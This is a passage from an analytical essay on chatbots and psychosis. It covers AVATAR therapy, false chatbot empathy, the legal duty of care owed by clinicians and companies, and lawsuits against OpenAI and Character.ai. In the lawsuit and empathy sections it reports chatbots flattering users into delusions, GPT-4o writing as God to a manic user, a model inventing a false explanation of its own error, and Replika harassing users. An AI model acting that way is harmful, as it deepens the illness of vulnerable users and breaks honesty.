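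A chatbot cannot simply copy the psychiatrist's questions, however. A psychiatrist asks for details to assess the patient, and can then act on what she learns. A chatbot that asked which compliments seemed meaningful would base its later replies on the man's answer, and twenty such questions could produce a new, detailed case for the mission. A chatbot should probably ask a few questions about his sleep and safety, and leave detailed exploration to a clinician.

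Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with the dials of belief*, are more hopeful about chatbots designed for the purpose. They offer only a sketch of one, which would go back over ambiguous social situations with a paranoid user and occasionally point out a harmless explanation. A clinician would oversee it and limit how long sessions last and how much the chatbot remembers. In its favour, they cite a trial published in 2024 in which conversations with GPT-4 Turbo durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. But most people who believe a conspiracy theory are not psychotic, so the result may not apply to delusions.

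### AVATAR therapy

AVATAR therapy seems to conflict with the view that clinicians should never pretend a delusion is true. The psychiatrist Julian Leff invented it in 2008 for people who hear distressing voices. The patient talks to a face on a screen that speaks as the persecuting voice and, in the early sessions, repeats the threats and insults the patient hears from it.

*Digital AVATAR therapy for distressing voices in psychosis* (Garety, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) describes how AVATAR therapy works. The patient first spends about 20 minutes creating the avatar. He chooses a face and listens to altered versions of the therapist's voice until one is close enough to the voice he hears. In each later session, he and the therapist plan what he will say. The therapist then goes to another room, watches him by webcam and speaks as the avatar through voice-changing software. The therapist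 can switch back to an ordinary voice at any time to encourage him. The patient practises standing up to the avatar, which becomes less hostile over the course of treatment and begins to acknowledge his good qualities. The dialogue lasts about ten minutes, and the patient and therapist discuss it afterwards.

*AVATAR therapy for auditory verbal hallucinations in people with psychosis* (Craig, Rus-Calafell and colleagues, 2018), the first large trial, compared the therapy with supportive counselling in 150 people. After 12 weeks, the severity of voices, on a scale of 0 to 44, had fallen by 3.8 points more with AVATAR therapy. By 24 weeks the groups no longer clearly differed, according to *Optimising AVATAR therapy for people who hear distressing voices* (Garety, Edwards and colleagues, 2021).

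The second trial, AVATAR2, randomly assigned 345 people with psychosis to usual care alone, or to usual care plus either a brief version of the therapy (six sessions) or an extended one (twelve sessions). The extended version also dealt with the patient's life history. The main measure was distress caused by voices, on a scale of 0 to 20. Participants started at about 16.

| Outcome, compared with usual care | Brief version | Extended version |
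|---|---|---|
| Distress at 16 weeks | 1.05 points lower | 1.60 points lower |
| Distress at 28 weeks | 0.62 points lower, not statistically significant | 1.06 points lower, not statistically significant |
| Frequency of voices | No statistically significant change | Lower at 16 and 28 weeks |
| Participants who completed treatment | 82% | 58% |

In *Audio Visual Assisted Therapy Aid for Refractory Auditory Hallucinations (AVATAR) therapy*, Opper, Henges and colleagues (2026) combined eight trials with 978 participants and found a small reduction in the severity of voices, similar to that from cognitive behavioural therapy. Many of the participants, though, had heard voices for years despite medication. Only one trial followed patients for longer than about three months.

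In one trial of the therapy that Opper and colleagues reviewed, voices got worse for 52 of 140 participants during early sessions, then gradually improved. The investigators considered five hospital admissions and one case of self-harm potentially related to the treatment. In AVATAR2, an independent committee attributed no serious adverse event to the therapy but could not rule out a connection in six. The extended group had more reports of serious events than the other groups, perhaps partly because its therapists saw patients more often and so heard about more such events.

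### Why this pretence may be acceptable

Patients in AVATAR therapy know that the therapist is speaking and have helped to design the avatar, so the pretence is similar to an actor's performance, which does not deceive the audience. They also choose the avatar's voice from versions of the therapist's own, which probably helps them understand the pretence better than any consent form could. Participants in AVATAR2 gave written consent, and the researchers excluded anyone who lacked capacity or was in an acute crisis.

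The therapist's control matters as much as the patient's knowledge. If the patient looks terrified, the therapist can stop speaking as the avatar and ask how he is. The therapist also decides when the avatar should back down, and talks with the patient afterwards about what happened. Rutter-Eley, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *It Felt Good to Be Able to Say That Out Loud*, interviewed 19 participants, including three who had dropped out. All described a strong relationship with their therapist, which often made the difficult early dialogues feel safer.

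One objection is that the therapy works only if the patient half forgets that it is a pretence. There is some truth in this, since the participants who dropped out told Rutter-Eley and colleagues that they had struggled with how realistic it was to talk to a digital version of the voice they heard. But people can be frightened by a film without believing it, and a patient who is briefly absorbed in the dialogue can likewise still say afterwards who was speaking.

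A more serious worry is that arguing with the avatar could confirm a patient's belief that the voice belongs to a real being that can threaten people and back down. The AVATAR2 results are reassuring. Distressing delusions declined in the extended group compared with usual care, and the difference was still present at 28 weeks. This was one of many secondary outcomes and the estimate is imprecise, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if the pretence were making delusions worse.

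These justifications would fail for some patients. The woman who thinks a spirit chooses her chatbot's words might think the same of the avatar. She could repeat the therapist's explanation correctly and still believe she was meeting her persecutor. She would not regard the meeting as a pretence, so her agreement to take part in a pretence would not justify it.

### If software spoke for the avatar

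A version in which AI speaks for the avatar is in development. According to *AVATAR*, a page from the NIHR Maudsley BRC, a London research centre, trained staff would support it, which could make the therapy available to many more people. Garety and colleagues also think AI could help patients practise on their phones between sessions, presumably without a therapist watching.

In the current therapy, the avatar repeats insults that the patient has reported and agreed to hear. An unsupervised language model could produce a new insult, which the patient might later hear from his own voices. It could also concede too early or too late, because it would have less information than a therapist about how frightened he was. The patient could use it for three hours at night instead of ten minutes in a clinic.

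Unsupervised software would also change what he consents to. He now agrees to let a particular therapist play a part, and he can hold that therapist responsible for every line. Nobody would have chosen the words he heard from the software. It would also be uncomfortably close to his symptom, because he would hear a persecuting voice at home with no person behind it and no fixed end.

The risks would be smaller if the software could use only phrases that the patient and therapist had approved, and if a therapist were present to stop it. One small trial in the review by Opper and colleagues used a pre-programmed avatar with a therapist taking part. It reported a large benefit, but its design carried a high risk of bias. A sensible next step would be to compare AI-voiced avatars with therapist-voiced ones, with a therapist watching both, before any patient used the AI version at home.

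### Expressions of empathy and friendship

AVATAR therapy involves pretence because the persecutor on the screen does not exist. Ordinary chatbots can involve pretence about their own feelings. If a chatbot has no feelings, sentences such as "I care about you" or "I've missed our talks" are false, even if they comfort the patient.

False sentences do not always deceive. Nobody who hears a recorded announcement that a railway company is "sorry" for a delay thinks the loudspeaker feels regret. A chatbot's sympathy is more likely to mislead because it responds to what the user has just written, as a friend's would, and continues for as long as the user likes.

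In ordinary life, fluent and attentive replies are good evidence that somebody is listening. A chatbot gives such replies when nobody is there. In *Speaking to no one*, Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026) call the resulting conflict "ontological dissonance" and argue that it can sustain delusions. Most people resolve it by treating the chatbot as a tool. A lonely or distressed user may find this harder, because it would mean giving up what feels like a relationship.

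The user's position has been compared to a "double bind", a term from a 1956 theory about families. For example, a parent asks a child for a hug but stiffens as the child approaches, so the child does wrong whether he comes closer or stays away. Similarly, a user who is attached to a chatbot feels that he is losing someone if he leaves, but to stay he has to ignore his knowledge that nobody is there. If he asks the chatbot about this, it replies that it cannot understand him, but its warm and attentive manner suggests that someone is listening.

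The user can resolve the contradiction by deciding that somebody is there but cannot speak freely. Disclaimers then support the delusion. In an exchange that Brosnahan and Lipińska invented as an illustration, the chatbot mentions that it follows guidelines, and the user concludes that it is "restricted". The man in case C might likewise respond to the truthful reply suggested earlier by deciding that the company had forced the chatbot to deny the mission.

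Their argument covers more than declarations of affection. They describe a model that got a calculation wrong and, when the user asked why, gave the equally unreliable explanation that it had been lazy and overconfident. This is a particular danger in case C, because the man might ask why the chatbot had praised him, and it could give a made-up motive. The company would do better to give the chatbot a fixed, accurate explanation, such as that training on people's ratings tends to produce praise.

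### How strong is the argument?

Brosnahan and Lipińska present their argument as philosophical. They draw on published cases and older theories of communication, and did not test the argument on users. They also assume that chatbots have no subjective experience. If that assumption were wrong, some of a chatbot's expressions of feeling might be true and some of its disclaimers false, though the man in case C would still be mistaken about his mission. They add a more speculative theory about the two halves of the brain, which is not necessary for the main argument.

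The argument explains why a person might go on believing after reading a clear disclaimer. But people with delusions also explain away what their doctors and families tell them, so chatbots may not be the reason that disclaimers fail. GPT-4o gave a correct warning to the woman who hoped to find her dead brother, but the warning did not prevent her psychosis. Her case shows that a disclaimer can fail, not that the warm tone around it was responsible.

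An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could randomly assign users a warm or neutral chatbot, with or without regular reminders that it is a program, and measure over several weeks how strongly users came to believe that the chatbot understood them. If Brosnahan and Lipińska are right, reminders should weaken this belief noticeably more in users of the neutral chatbot. Researchers would have to begin with healthy volunteers and stop if anyone became unwell, so the results might not apply fully to people with psychosis.

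The content of the reminder probably matters too. Morrin and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to take a language model's advice if they thought it was intelligent, while whether they thought it was conscious mattered less. Telling a user "I am an AI and have no feelings" may therefore correct the less important mistake. The man in case C already knows he is using a chatbot, so he would learn more from "I praise most people's questions, and I have no special knowledge about you".

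Another problem is that people soon stop reading a notice that appears every evening. Brosnahan and Lipińska, who make this point, conclude that companies should change the conversation itself, for example by interrupting it or limiting how much carries over between sessions. They also discuss Lipińska's proposal that chatbots should not simulate abilities they lack. Taken strictly, this might rule out even "I think", since the phrase implies a thinker. Such a chatbot would be awkward to use, and it is unclear how much the restriction would protect people.

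### The case for warmth

A patient who knows she is using a machine may still find a kind reply helpful. Nobody has deceived her, and insisting on a cold chatbot for her own protection would be condescending. Brosnahan and Lipińska accept that some people enjoy a chatbot's fluency without forgetting what it is. Morrin and colleagues add that some patients find it very hard to trust a therapist. Short, structured conversations with a chatbot might let them practise expressing a feeling or disagreeing before they try it with a person.

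The same researchers also suspect that warmth makes a chatbot's claims more believable. This would help when the chatbot encouraged a patient to see her doctor, but harm her when it praised her plan for a company. Once she is ill, knowing that the chatbot is a machine may no longer protect her, as in case B.

Companies could keep much of the kindness without the false claims. A chatbot can say "Four nights without sleep sounds exhausting", which is about the user and is true whether or not the chatbot feels anything. "I'm worried about you, and I'll always be here" makes claims about the chatbot, and the second is false of any product that a company can withdraw. A chatbot can also be gentle while telling a user that he is wrong. Brosnahan and Lipińska would probably reply that even the remark about sleep implies a sympathetic listener. That is a reasonable concern for someone who is already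 deluded about the chatbot, but for most users the remark seems an acceptable compromise.

Families and clinicians need similar care when they tell a patient the truth. Brosnahan and Lipińska warn that correction alone can make things worse, because it threatens something the patient values and offers nothing in its place. The man in case C has stopped seeing the friends who doubted him. Someone who told him that the chatbot was only a program would be asking him to give up his main source of company. He might find the truth easier to accept if one of those friends came round for dinner first.

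## The duty of care of clinicians, services and companies

Clinicians, health services and companies that recommend, supply or build chatbots may owe a legal duty of care to the man in case C, although his friends have no legal obligation to help him. A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to particular people. What counts as reasonable differs between clinicians, services and companies because they know different things about the patient and control different parts of the chatbot's use.

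### Moral duty and legal negligence

The moral duty of care concerns how people should act before anything goes wrong, whereas courts mostly decide afterwards who should pay. Walking past a stranger drowning in a shallow pond is wrong, but in England it is generally not illegal. A clinician who recommends a chatbot to a recently manic patient without mentioning the risk has been careless, even if the patient stays well and so has nothing to sue for.

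To win a negligence claim in England or the United States, a person normally has to prove four things. If the woman in case B sued her clinic, they would be:

1. Duty: the clinic owed her care. This is easy to show, because she is its patient.
2. Breach: the clinic did less than a reasonable clinic would have done, for example by never asking how she was using the chatbot.
3. Causation: she would probably have avoided the harm if the clinic had taken proper care.
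4. Damage: she suffered a kind of harm that the law recognises, such as a worse illness or lost savings. Embarrassment would not be enough.

English courts usually judge breach of duty by asking whether a responsible body of clinicians would have acted in the same way. Chatbots are so new that courts have little established practice to compare a clinician's conduct with. Another approach is to weigh the precaution against the risk. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand wrote that leaving out a precaution is careless if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the chance of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of the loss.

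Suppose a telephone call to a patient costs a clinic £10 of a nurse's time, and a manic relapse costs £15,000. If the calls prevent one relapse per 100 patients, the expected loss prevented per patient (*PL*) is £150, and the clinic should make them. Even at one relapse per 1,000 patients, *PL* is £15, which is more than the £10 cost of the call. These figures are invented, but they show that a cheap precaution can be worth taking when nobody knows the exact risk.

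### What clinicians owe

Telling a patient to "try ChatGPT" is a recommendation, even if nobody writes it down. The clinician should know roughly how the product behaves, what the patient will use it for and whether the patient's history makes that use risky, and should arrange to follow up. The woman in case A already has regular blood tests for her lithium, and a nurse could ask her about the chatbot at the same visit.

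More often, a patient will already be using a chatbot that no clinician recommended. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) cites an American Psychological Association survey of 1,200 psychologists, 77% of whom had treated patients who used AI for mental health support. Patients may not mention this use. In a US survey of about 1,000 people aged 12 to 21, 63% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. The survey did not ask specifically about telling doctors, and adults may be less secretive. But the young people who had sought this advice were more likely than the others to have recently discussed their mental health with a doctor, so some doctors probably missed a chance to ask about chatbot use.

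Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, suggest questions in five areas, whose initials spell the name:

- AI use: which chatbots does the patient use, how often, and what personal information do they share?
- Why: what does the chatbot offer that other people or services do not?
- Attachment: what is it like when the patient cannot use it?
- Reality and risk: has it responded to the patient's beliefs differently from other people? Has it played a part in a crisis or in decisions about treatment?
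- Effect on functioning: has it changed the patient's sleep, work or relationships?

The question about beliefs would suit the man in case C because he could answer it without having to admit that anything was wrong. He could say that his friends laughed at him and the chatbot understood him. The question about sleep matters most in case B.

Hudon and colleagues also advise recording in the medical notes how the patient uses the chatbot, what it means to them and any benefits or risks. They consider "uses ChatGPT" too brief to be useful. In case B a nurse might write: "Uses our chatbot from midnight to about 5 a.m. most nights to plan a company. Says it understands the plan better than her sister does. Sleeping two to three hours. Doctor to see her today."

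AWARE is a teaching aid that has not yet been validated. Hudon and colleagues developed it from published research, without a formal study of clinicians or patients, and they do not intend it as a screening test or a risk measure. A worrying answer should lead to an ordinary psychiatric assessment. The framework depends on what patients report, and the woman in case B might sincerely answer that the chatbot has improved her work and that she no longer needs much sleep. The clinician should therefore also ask her sister, if the woman agrees, or look with the woman at the times of her messages.

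A clinician would struggle to defend never asking a patient with a history of psychosis or mania about AI use, since the first question takes less than a minute. The duty of care does not require a full interview about AI with every patient, and Hudon and colleagues do not propose one. Kahlon and colleagues describe an approach where the clinician asks about the benefits of chatbot use before the concerns and invites patients to bring their conversations to appointments. This seems wiser than starting with a warning, because a patient who expects disapproval may stop mentioning the chatbot.

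### What services owe

A nurse who asks good questions may still be unable to protect a patient from a badly chosen product, because the service chooses the product, signs the contract and decides how many staff will supervise it.

*Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a forensic psychiatry journal, distinguishes products designed for mental health from general-purpose chatbots. Products of the first kind, such as Wysa, are designed under the supervision of mental health professionals, often use scripted replies and are labelled as supplements to professional care. General-purpose chatbots have no such supervision, and their makers have an incentive to keep people using them. The woman in case A needed only to record her mood and sleep. She could have done this with a scripted diary, which she could not have used to spend the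 night planning a company. The clinic's most important mistake may therefore have been to choose a product that could do far more than she needed.

A service should also ask whom the company tested its product on. Hudon and colleagues warn against applying evidence about one kind of chatbot to another. A good result for a scripted program in people with mild depression is weak evidence about open-ended conversation with someone who has had three manic episodes. If the company has no evidence about such patients, the service could offer the product to only a few of them at first and see those patients more often.

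Supervision needs a named person with time to do it. Suppose the software sends an alert on Friday evening to an inbox that nobody opens until Monday. If the patient's sister rang nobody because she believed the clinic was watching, the patient may be worse off than with no alert system. Courts sometimes hold that people who take on a task must do it carefully if others rely on them. A service that cannot respond at weekends should tell patients so and give them the number of somebody who can.

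In law, clinicians abandon a patient when they end necessary care without proper notice or a replacement. A service can do something similar gradually. It might give a patient a chatbot, move her appointments from every month to every three months because she "has support", and then cancel one when a nurse is ill. Jane, the patient invented by Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon, lost her weekly sessions in much the same way. A simple safeguard is never to count a chatbot conversation as a contact with the service. Appointments should become less frequent only if a clinician has decided that this particular patient needs fewer.

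Staff shortages complicate the duty of care. A chatbot that saves nurses an hour a day could let them visit sicker patients, and it would be wrong to dismiss that benefit. The service would have to check that nurses spend the hour with patients. It also needs a plan for losing the product, since even well-known ones can close, as Woebot has.

A service cannot transfer all of its responsibility to the company that supplies the AI. Their contract may determine which of them eventually pays compensation, but the patient went to the clinic for help and had no part in the contract. English law sometimes holds a hospital responsible for care that it has paid someone else to provide.

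### The argument for a company's duty

The case for a duty on companies has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The company knows that some of its users are psychotic or manic.
2. It can change the chatbot, and observe how people use it, after release.
3. It can reduce the risk to these users at a reasonable cost.
4. Anyone who knowingly exposes other people to a risk of serious harm should reduce that risk if the cost is reasonable.
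5. The company therefore owes these users reasonable care.

The first premise is hard to deny. OpenAI's own estimate implies many thousands of such users, even if most of those it counted were false positives. A company without an estimate could conclude the same from the size of its audience.

*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) supports the second premise by comparing chatbots with novels and video games. Its title refers to Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero kills himself and which people linked to suicides among young readers. A chatbot company has much less control over each sentence than Goethe had, but unlike him, it can see who is reading and change its product after release.

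| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can its maker change it after release? | Only in a new edition | Yes, through updates | Yes, at any time |
| Can its maker see how people use it? | Hardly at all | Often, as overall patterns | Yes, including individual conversations |
| Does it adapt to the user? | No | Within set rules | Yes, on almost any subject |
| Does it have natural stopping points? | Chapters and an ending | Usually | No |

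Voinea and colleagues hold people responsible for harm that a reasonably prudent person could foresee and prevent. By this standard, a novelist has little responsibility after publication, a game company has more, and a chatbot company has the most. The game company Riot Games, for example, used data on players' behaviour to detect and discourage abuse in *League of Legends*. The company behind the companion chatbot Replika changed it after it began sexually harassing users.

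Voinea and colleagues think that companies make chatbots hard to keep separate from real life. Many people use a companion chatbot as a game of make-believe, knowing that nobody is there. But the app looks like one for texting friends, and the chatbot remembers earlier conversations and may write that it missed the user yesterday. Voinea and colleagues call this "leaky" fiction. A company that deliberately blurs the line to keep people talking can hardly blame users for getting confused.

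The comparison with fiction fits the man in case C less well, because he believes that the chatbot has chosen him and he never agreed to play a game. Voinea and colleagues name children, teenagers and people with insecure attachments as especially likely to confuse fiction with reality, but do not discuss psychosis. Their argument from foresight and control still applies to him, because it does not depend on whether he thought he was playing.

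The second premise only partly applies to a company that releases a model for anyone to download, because the company cannot see the conversations or correct the copies. It would therefore owe more care before release, as a novelist does, and whoever builds an app from the model would take on much of the continuing duty.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the safeguard. OpenAI's newer models endorse delusions much less than GPT-4o did in the same test, so a large reduction is possible. But safeguards have drawbacks for users as well as for companies. In interviews that Kahlon and colleagues cite, some people who used chatbots for support felt rejected by a safety message at their lowest moment, and one began to censor what they wrote. A company that interrupted every sad conversation could drive away people whom the chatbot was helping. Reducing flattery for all users would do less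 of this harm than putting a crisis notice in every other reply.

Voinea and colleagues ask companies to keep working to limit harm, though they do not expect them to prevent all of it. They want companies to test a chatbot before release, remind users clearly that it is artificial, give them tools that show how long they have spent on it, undergo outside audits, and update the chatbot when a pattern of harm appears. If grave harms kept recurring despite all this, a company might have to restrict or withdraw the chatbot.

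A company does not reduce its duty of care by avoiding looking at how people use its products, because the standard is what a prudent company could foresee. For example, a company that stopped counting manic users would still know that it had some.

### Objections

A company can owe a duty of care to people with whom it has no professional relationship. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman became ill after drinking ginger beer that, she said, contained a snail. A friend had bought the bottle, so she had no contract with the manufacturer. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the manufacturer could still owe her a duty of care. A chatbot company could likewise owe its users a reasonably safe product. It would not have to treat them or plan their care, because it has neither examined them nor promised to treat them.

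The extent of a company's duty may depend on what its chatbot does. According to the forensic psychiatry editorial, a licensed professional who gave some of the advice that chatbots have reportedly given would probably breach their duty to the patient. Holding a general-purpose chatbot to a psychiatrist's standard whenever a user mentions a bad mood would be excessive. The comparison with a professional is fairer if the chatbot claims to be a licensed therapist, and journalists have found some that do.

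Adults have the right to take risks, and many would resent a company that treated them as patients. This is a good reason to leave a well-informed adult free to use a companion chatbot that others find unhealthy. The reason is weaker in case C, where the man did not know about the risk, and in case B, where the woman's illness has altered her choices. Neither of them chose how strongly the chatbot flatters people, and a company can reduce that flattery without taking away anyone's freedom to talk to the chatbot.

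Companies also point to terms that rule out medical use. In November 2025, OpenAI relied partly on its terms in answering a suit over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. It argued that he had misused ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. A warning can be a reasonable precaution, but a poor one if the company knows that people ignore it. The forensic psychiatry editorial cites survey data suggesting that more Americans may turn to ChatGPT for mental health support than to any single health service. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a business from using its terms to exclude liability to consumers for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. Under the Act, personal injury includes harm to a person's mental condition.

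A company may be able to foresee a kind of reaction among its users even if it cannot foresee one person's reaction. Nobody could have predicted that the man in case C would read a compliment as a summons. OpenAI has made a related argument in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

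In the English case *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1964), workmen had dug a trench in a pavement and laid a long-handled hammer in front of it as a barrier. Sighted people could see the hammer, but Mr Haley, who was blind, missed it with his stick, fell and lost most of his hearing. The House of Lords found the board liable. About 1 person in 500 in the area was blind, so the board should have expected blind pedestrians, even though it had never heard of Mr Haley. OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania works out at about 1 user in 1,400 each week. That is a smaller proportion, but far more people use ChatGPT than walked along that pavement. More importantly, a light fence would have protected Mr Haley, whereas no company knows how to make a chatbot that nobody can misread. This affects how much care is reasonable, but the company still owes some care.

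Uncertainty about cause is a much bigger obstacle in court. Suppose, as before, that 12 of 100 women like the one in case A would become manic without a chatbot, and 15 would with one. If the chatbot protected nobody, it made the difference for 3 of the 15. The probability that it did so for any particular woman is

(15 − 12) / 15 = 20%.

Courts normally require a probability of more than 50% that the defendant caused the harm. On these figures alone, all 15 women would lose, although the chatbot had harmed three of them. The chatbot would have to more than double the risk, from 12 in 100 to above 24 in 100, before a typical woman could win. Her chances could improve if her conversations showed, for example, that she was about to go to bed when the chatbot talked her into working on the company until morning.

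The difficulty of proving that a company caused harm affects compensation more than the duty of care. A company should take a cheap precaution even if none of the people it would otherwise harm could prove their case. If anything, the difficulty is a reason not to rely on lawsuits alone.

Free speech is the most distinctively American objection. Two people who became critically ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* sued its publisher, and in 1991 a US appeals court ruled against them, partly because it did not want to discourage people from publishing ideas. A chatbot company could argue that its replies deserve the same protection, and that its users have a right to receive them. One answer is that late-night notifications, memory and training on approval are design choices, which a court can judge without censoring an opinion. This distinction is useful but imperfect, because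 training a chatbot to flatter less changes the words it produces, so a court that required it would influence speech to some extent.

### What the courts have decided

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an early test of the free speech argument. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.ai after the death of her 14-year-old son, whose case Dutta Roy discusses. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She allowed most of the claims to continue, including negligence. She also accepted that the app could count as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

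This was a ruling on a request to dismiss the case, so Judge Conway assumed that the allegations were true and decided whether they would amount to a valid claim. She did not find that the chatbot had caused the boy's death. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which Megan Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury considered the evidence.

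The largest group of cases against OpenAI is in San Francisco. In February 2026 a court ordered the coordination of twelve suits alleging, among other things, that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases described in the request for coordination concerned deaths. Coordination assigns cases that raise similar questions to one judge and does not decide whether any of the claims is true.

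By December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, whereas someone who sues a service provider generally has to prove carelessness. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, while the families argue that it is a product with a defective design because it put emotional intimacy before safety. If OpenAI wins this argument, the families could still sue for negligence, but they would have more to prove.

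The suit closest to case B came in July 2026. Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, alleges that he told ChatGPT about his diagnosis and medication and that it used this information to keep him talking (So (2026), in *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user’s brush with death*). While he was manic in 2025, he alleges, GPT-4o encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ, sometimes wrote as God, and did not direct him to a doctor or a crisis line when he asked for help. He attempted suicide and survived. He is seeking damages and a court order requiring better safeguards.

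If Lines can prove that he disclosed his diagnosis, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it could not have known he was at risk. He will still have to prove causation, and because he was already manic during these conversations, the most plausible claim is that ChatGPT made the episode worse or more dangerous. The complaint gives only his side, and no court has ruled on his allegations. OpenAI's defences in the coordinated cases show some of what it may argue in reply.

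In September 2026 another man sued, alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by giving him unlicensed medical advice about his mental health, and that this led to a crisis (CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*). In late October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had in effect practised medicine by planning how she should reduce her medication (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Plaintiffs in cases like these are trying to hold a chatbot to rules written for doctors. Their claims could succeed even if a court rejected a general duty to protect people with mental illness, but such claims would be of little help to the man in case C, who never asked for medical advice.

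*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes thirteen other suits that plaintiffs had already filed on 13 and 14 October. One is a proposed class action about children's data, and four are by individuals or their families. Two of these plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic, according to their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026). Hill had wanted to communicate with someone who had died, and Works had wanted a reliable source of information. The lawyers say both are recovering.

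The attorneys general of eight states brought the other suits. They mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were not, and their examples of harm include encouraging paranoia and delusions. They also allege that OpenAI tried to make users dependent, citing sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence. These too are only allegations. Suing over safety claims avoids part of the problem of causation, since a state can try to prove that a claim was misleading without proving that ChatGPT made a particular person ill.

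Courts have occasionally intervened before deciding a case. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended for about three weeks. His former girlfriend alleged that ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her and that he would use it to threaten her (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). The order shows that a company can restrict one dangerous account without changing the chatbot for everyone.

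As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found a chatbot company liable for causing or worsening a user's psychosis or mania. Courts have allowed some of these claims to continue, and some have settled without a decision on whether they would have succeeded.

### The duties in cases A, B and C

In case A nobody has been harmed, so nobody could sue, but most of the clinic's moral duty arises at this stage. The clinic can still choose the scripted diary, book the first review and, if the woman agrees, tell her sister whom to ring. All of this is easier now than it will be once she is manic.

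In case B, the clinic was not obviously negligent. Mania can develop within days, so a clinic that asked about the chatbot every three months might miss it through bad luck. If the woman's sister rang to say that the woman was awake all night and nobody called back, the breach would be much clearer. The company that supplied the chatbot has a weaker defence than the maker of a general-purpose one would, because it sold the product to a psychiatric clinic and should have foreseen that a user might become manic. It should at least have let the clinic switch off conversation at night.

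No clinician had a duty to the man in case C while none knew him. If he saw a family doctor about poor sleep, that doctor would have a duty to him. A careful doctor would ask what was keeping him up and, on hearing that it was a chatbot, what he talked about with it. Otherwise only the company is in a position to take care. Before he became ill, it owed him what it owed all its users, including a chatbot that did not flatter them into false beliefs. Once he wrote that the chatbot had chosen him for a mission, the company had a warning about him in particular, and a reasonable company would have prepared its chatbot to respond to such a message.

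If he recovered and sued, he would still have to prove that the company had been careless and that he would probably have stayed well, or been less ill, without the flattery. In England he would normally also have to show that he had a recognised psychiatric illness, because courts do not award damages for a strange belief or lost friends alone. His best evidence would be the conversations. He may well be embarrassed by them and want to delete his account, so whoever helps him recover should suggest that he save a copy first.

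## Monitoring conversations and warning others

When the man in case C writes that the chatbot has chosen him for a mission, the company has evidence that he may be ill, and possibly nobody else does. The company can notice the message only if it monitors what its users write, and it may have to tell someone else if it wants to do more than change the chatbot's reply. Clinicians have long faced the question of whether to tell someone else about a patient, and they have rules for it.

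### Confidentiality and its exceptions

Medical confidentiality is a clinician's duty to keep private what she learns about a patient by treating him. It respects the patient's wishes and makes treatment possible, because a man who thought his employer would find out that he hears voices might never mention them.

The duty of confidentiality has exceptions. A clinician can share information if the patient agrees or if a law or court requires it. If the patient lacks capacity, the clinician can tell the people looking after him what they need to know. She can also usually disclose information to prevent serious harm to another person. In the English case *W v Egdell* (1990), a psychiatrist examined a detained patient who had killed five people, concluded that he was still dangerous, and sent the report to the patient's hospital against the patient's wishes. The Court of Appeal held that public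 safety justified the disclosure, but it did not hold that the psychiatrist was obliged to make it.

A clinic owes this duty for conversations with a chatbot it supplies, but the company behind a general-purpose chatbot usually does not.

### Tarasoff v. Regents

In California, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) went further than *Egdell*. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his therapist he was going to kill a young woman. According to the court's opinion, he did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians decided he needed to be confined and told the campus police, who found him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her.

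Her parents sued, and the California Supreme Court held that the therapists could owe her a duty even though she was not their patient. Once therapists determine, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to an identifiable person, they must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, that might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

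Lior (2026) explains in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* that the law has varied since. California put the duty into a statute in 1985. Since a 2013 amendment, therapists can fulfil it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Twenty-nine US states now require therapists to warn or protect, 17 permit them to, and four recognise no such duty.

### The British Columbia case

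In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff reviewed and closed the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

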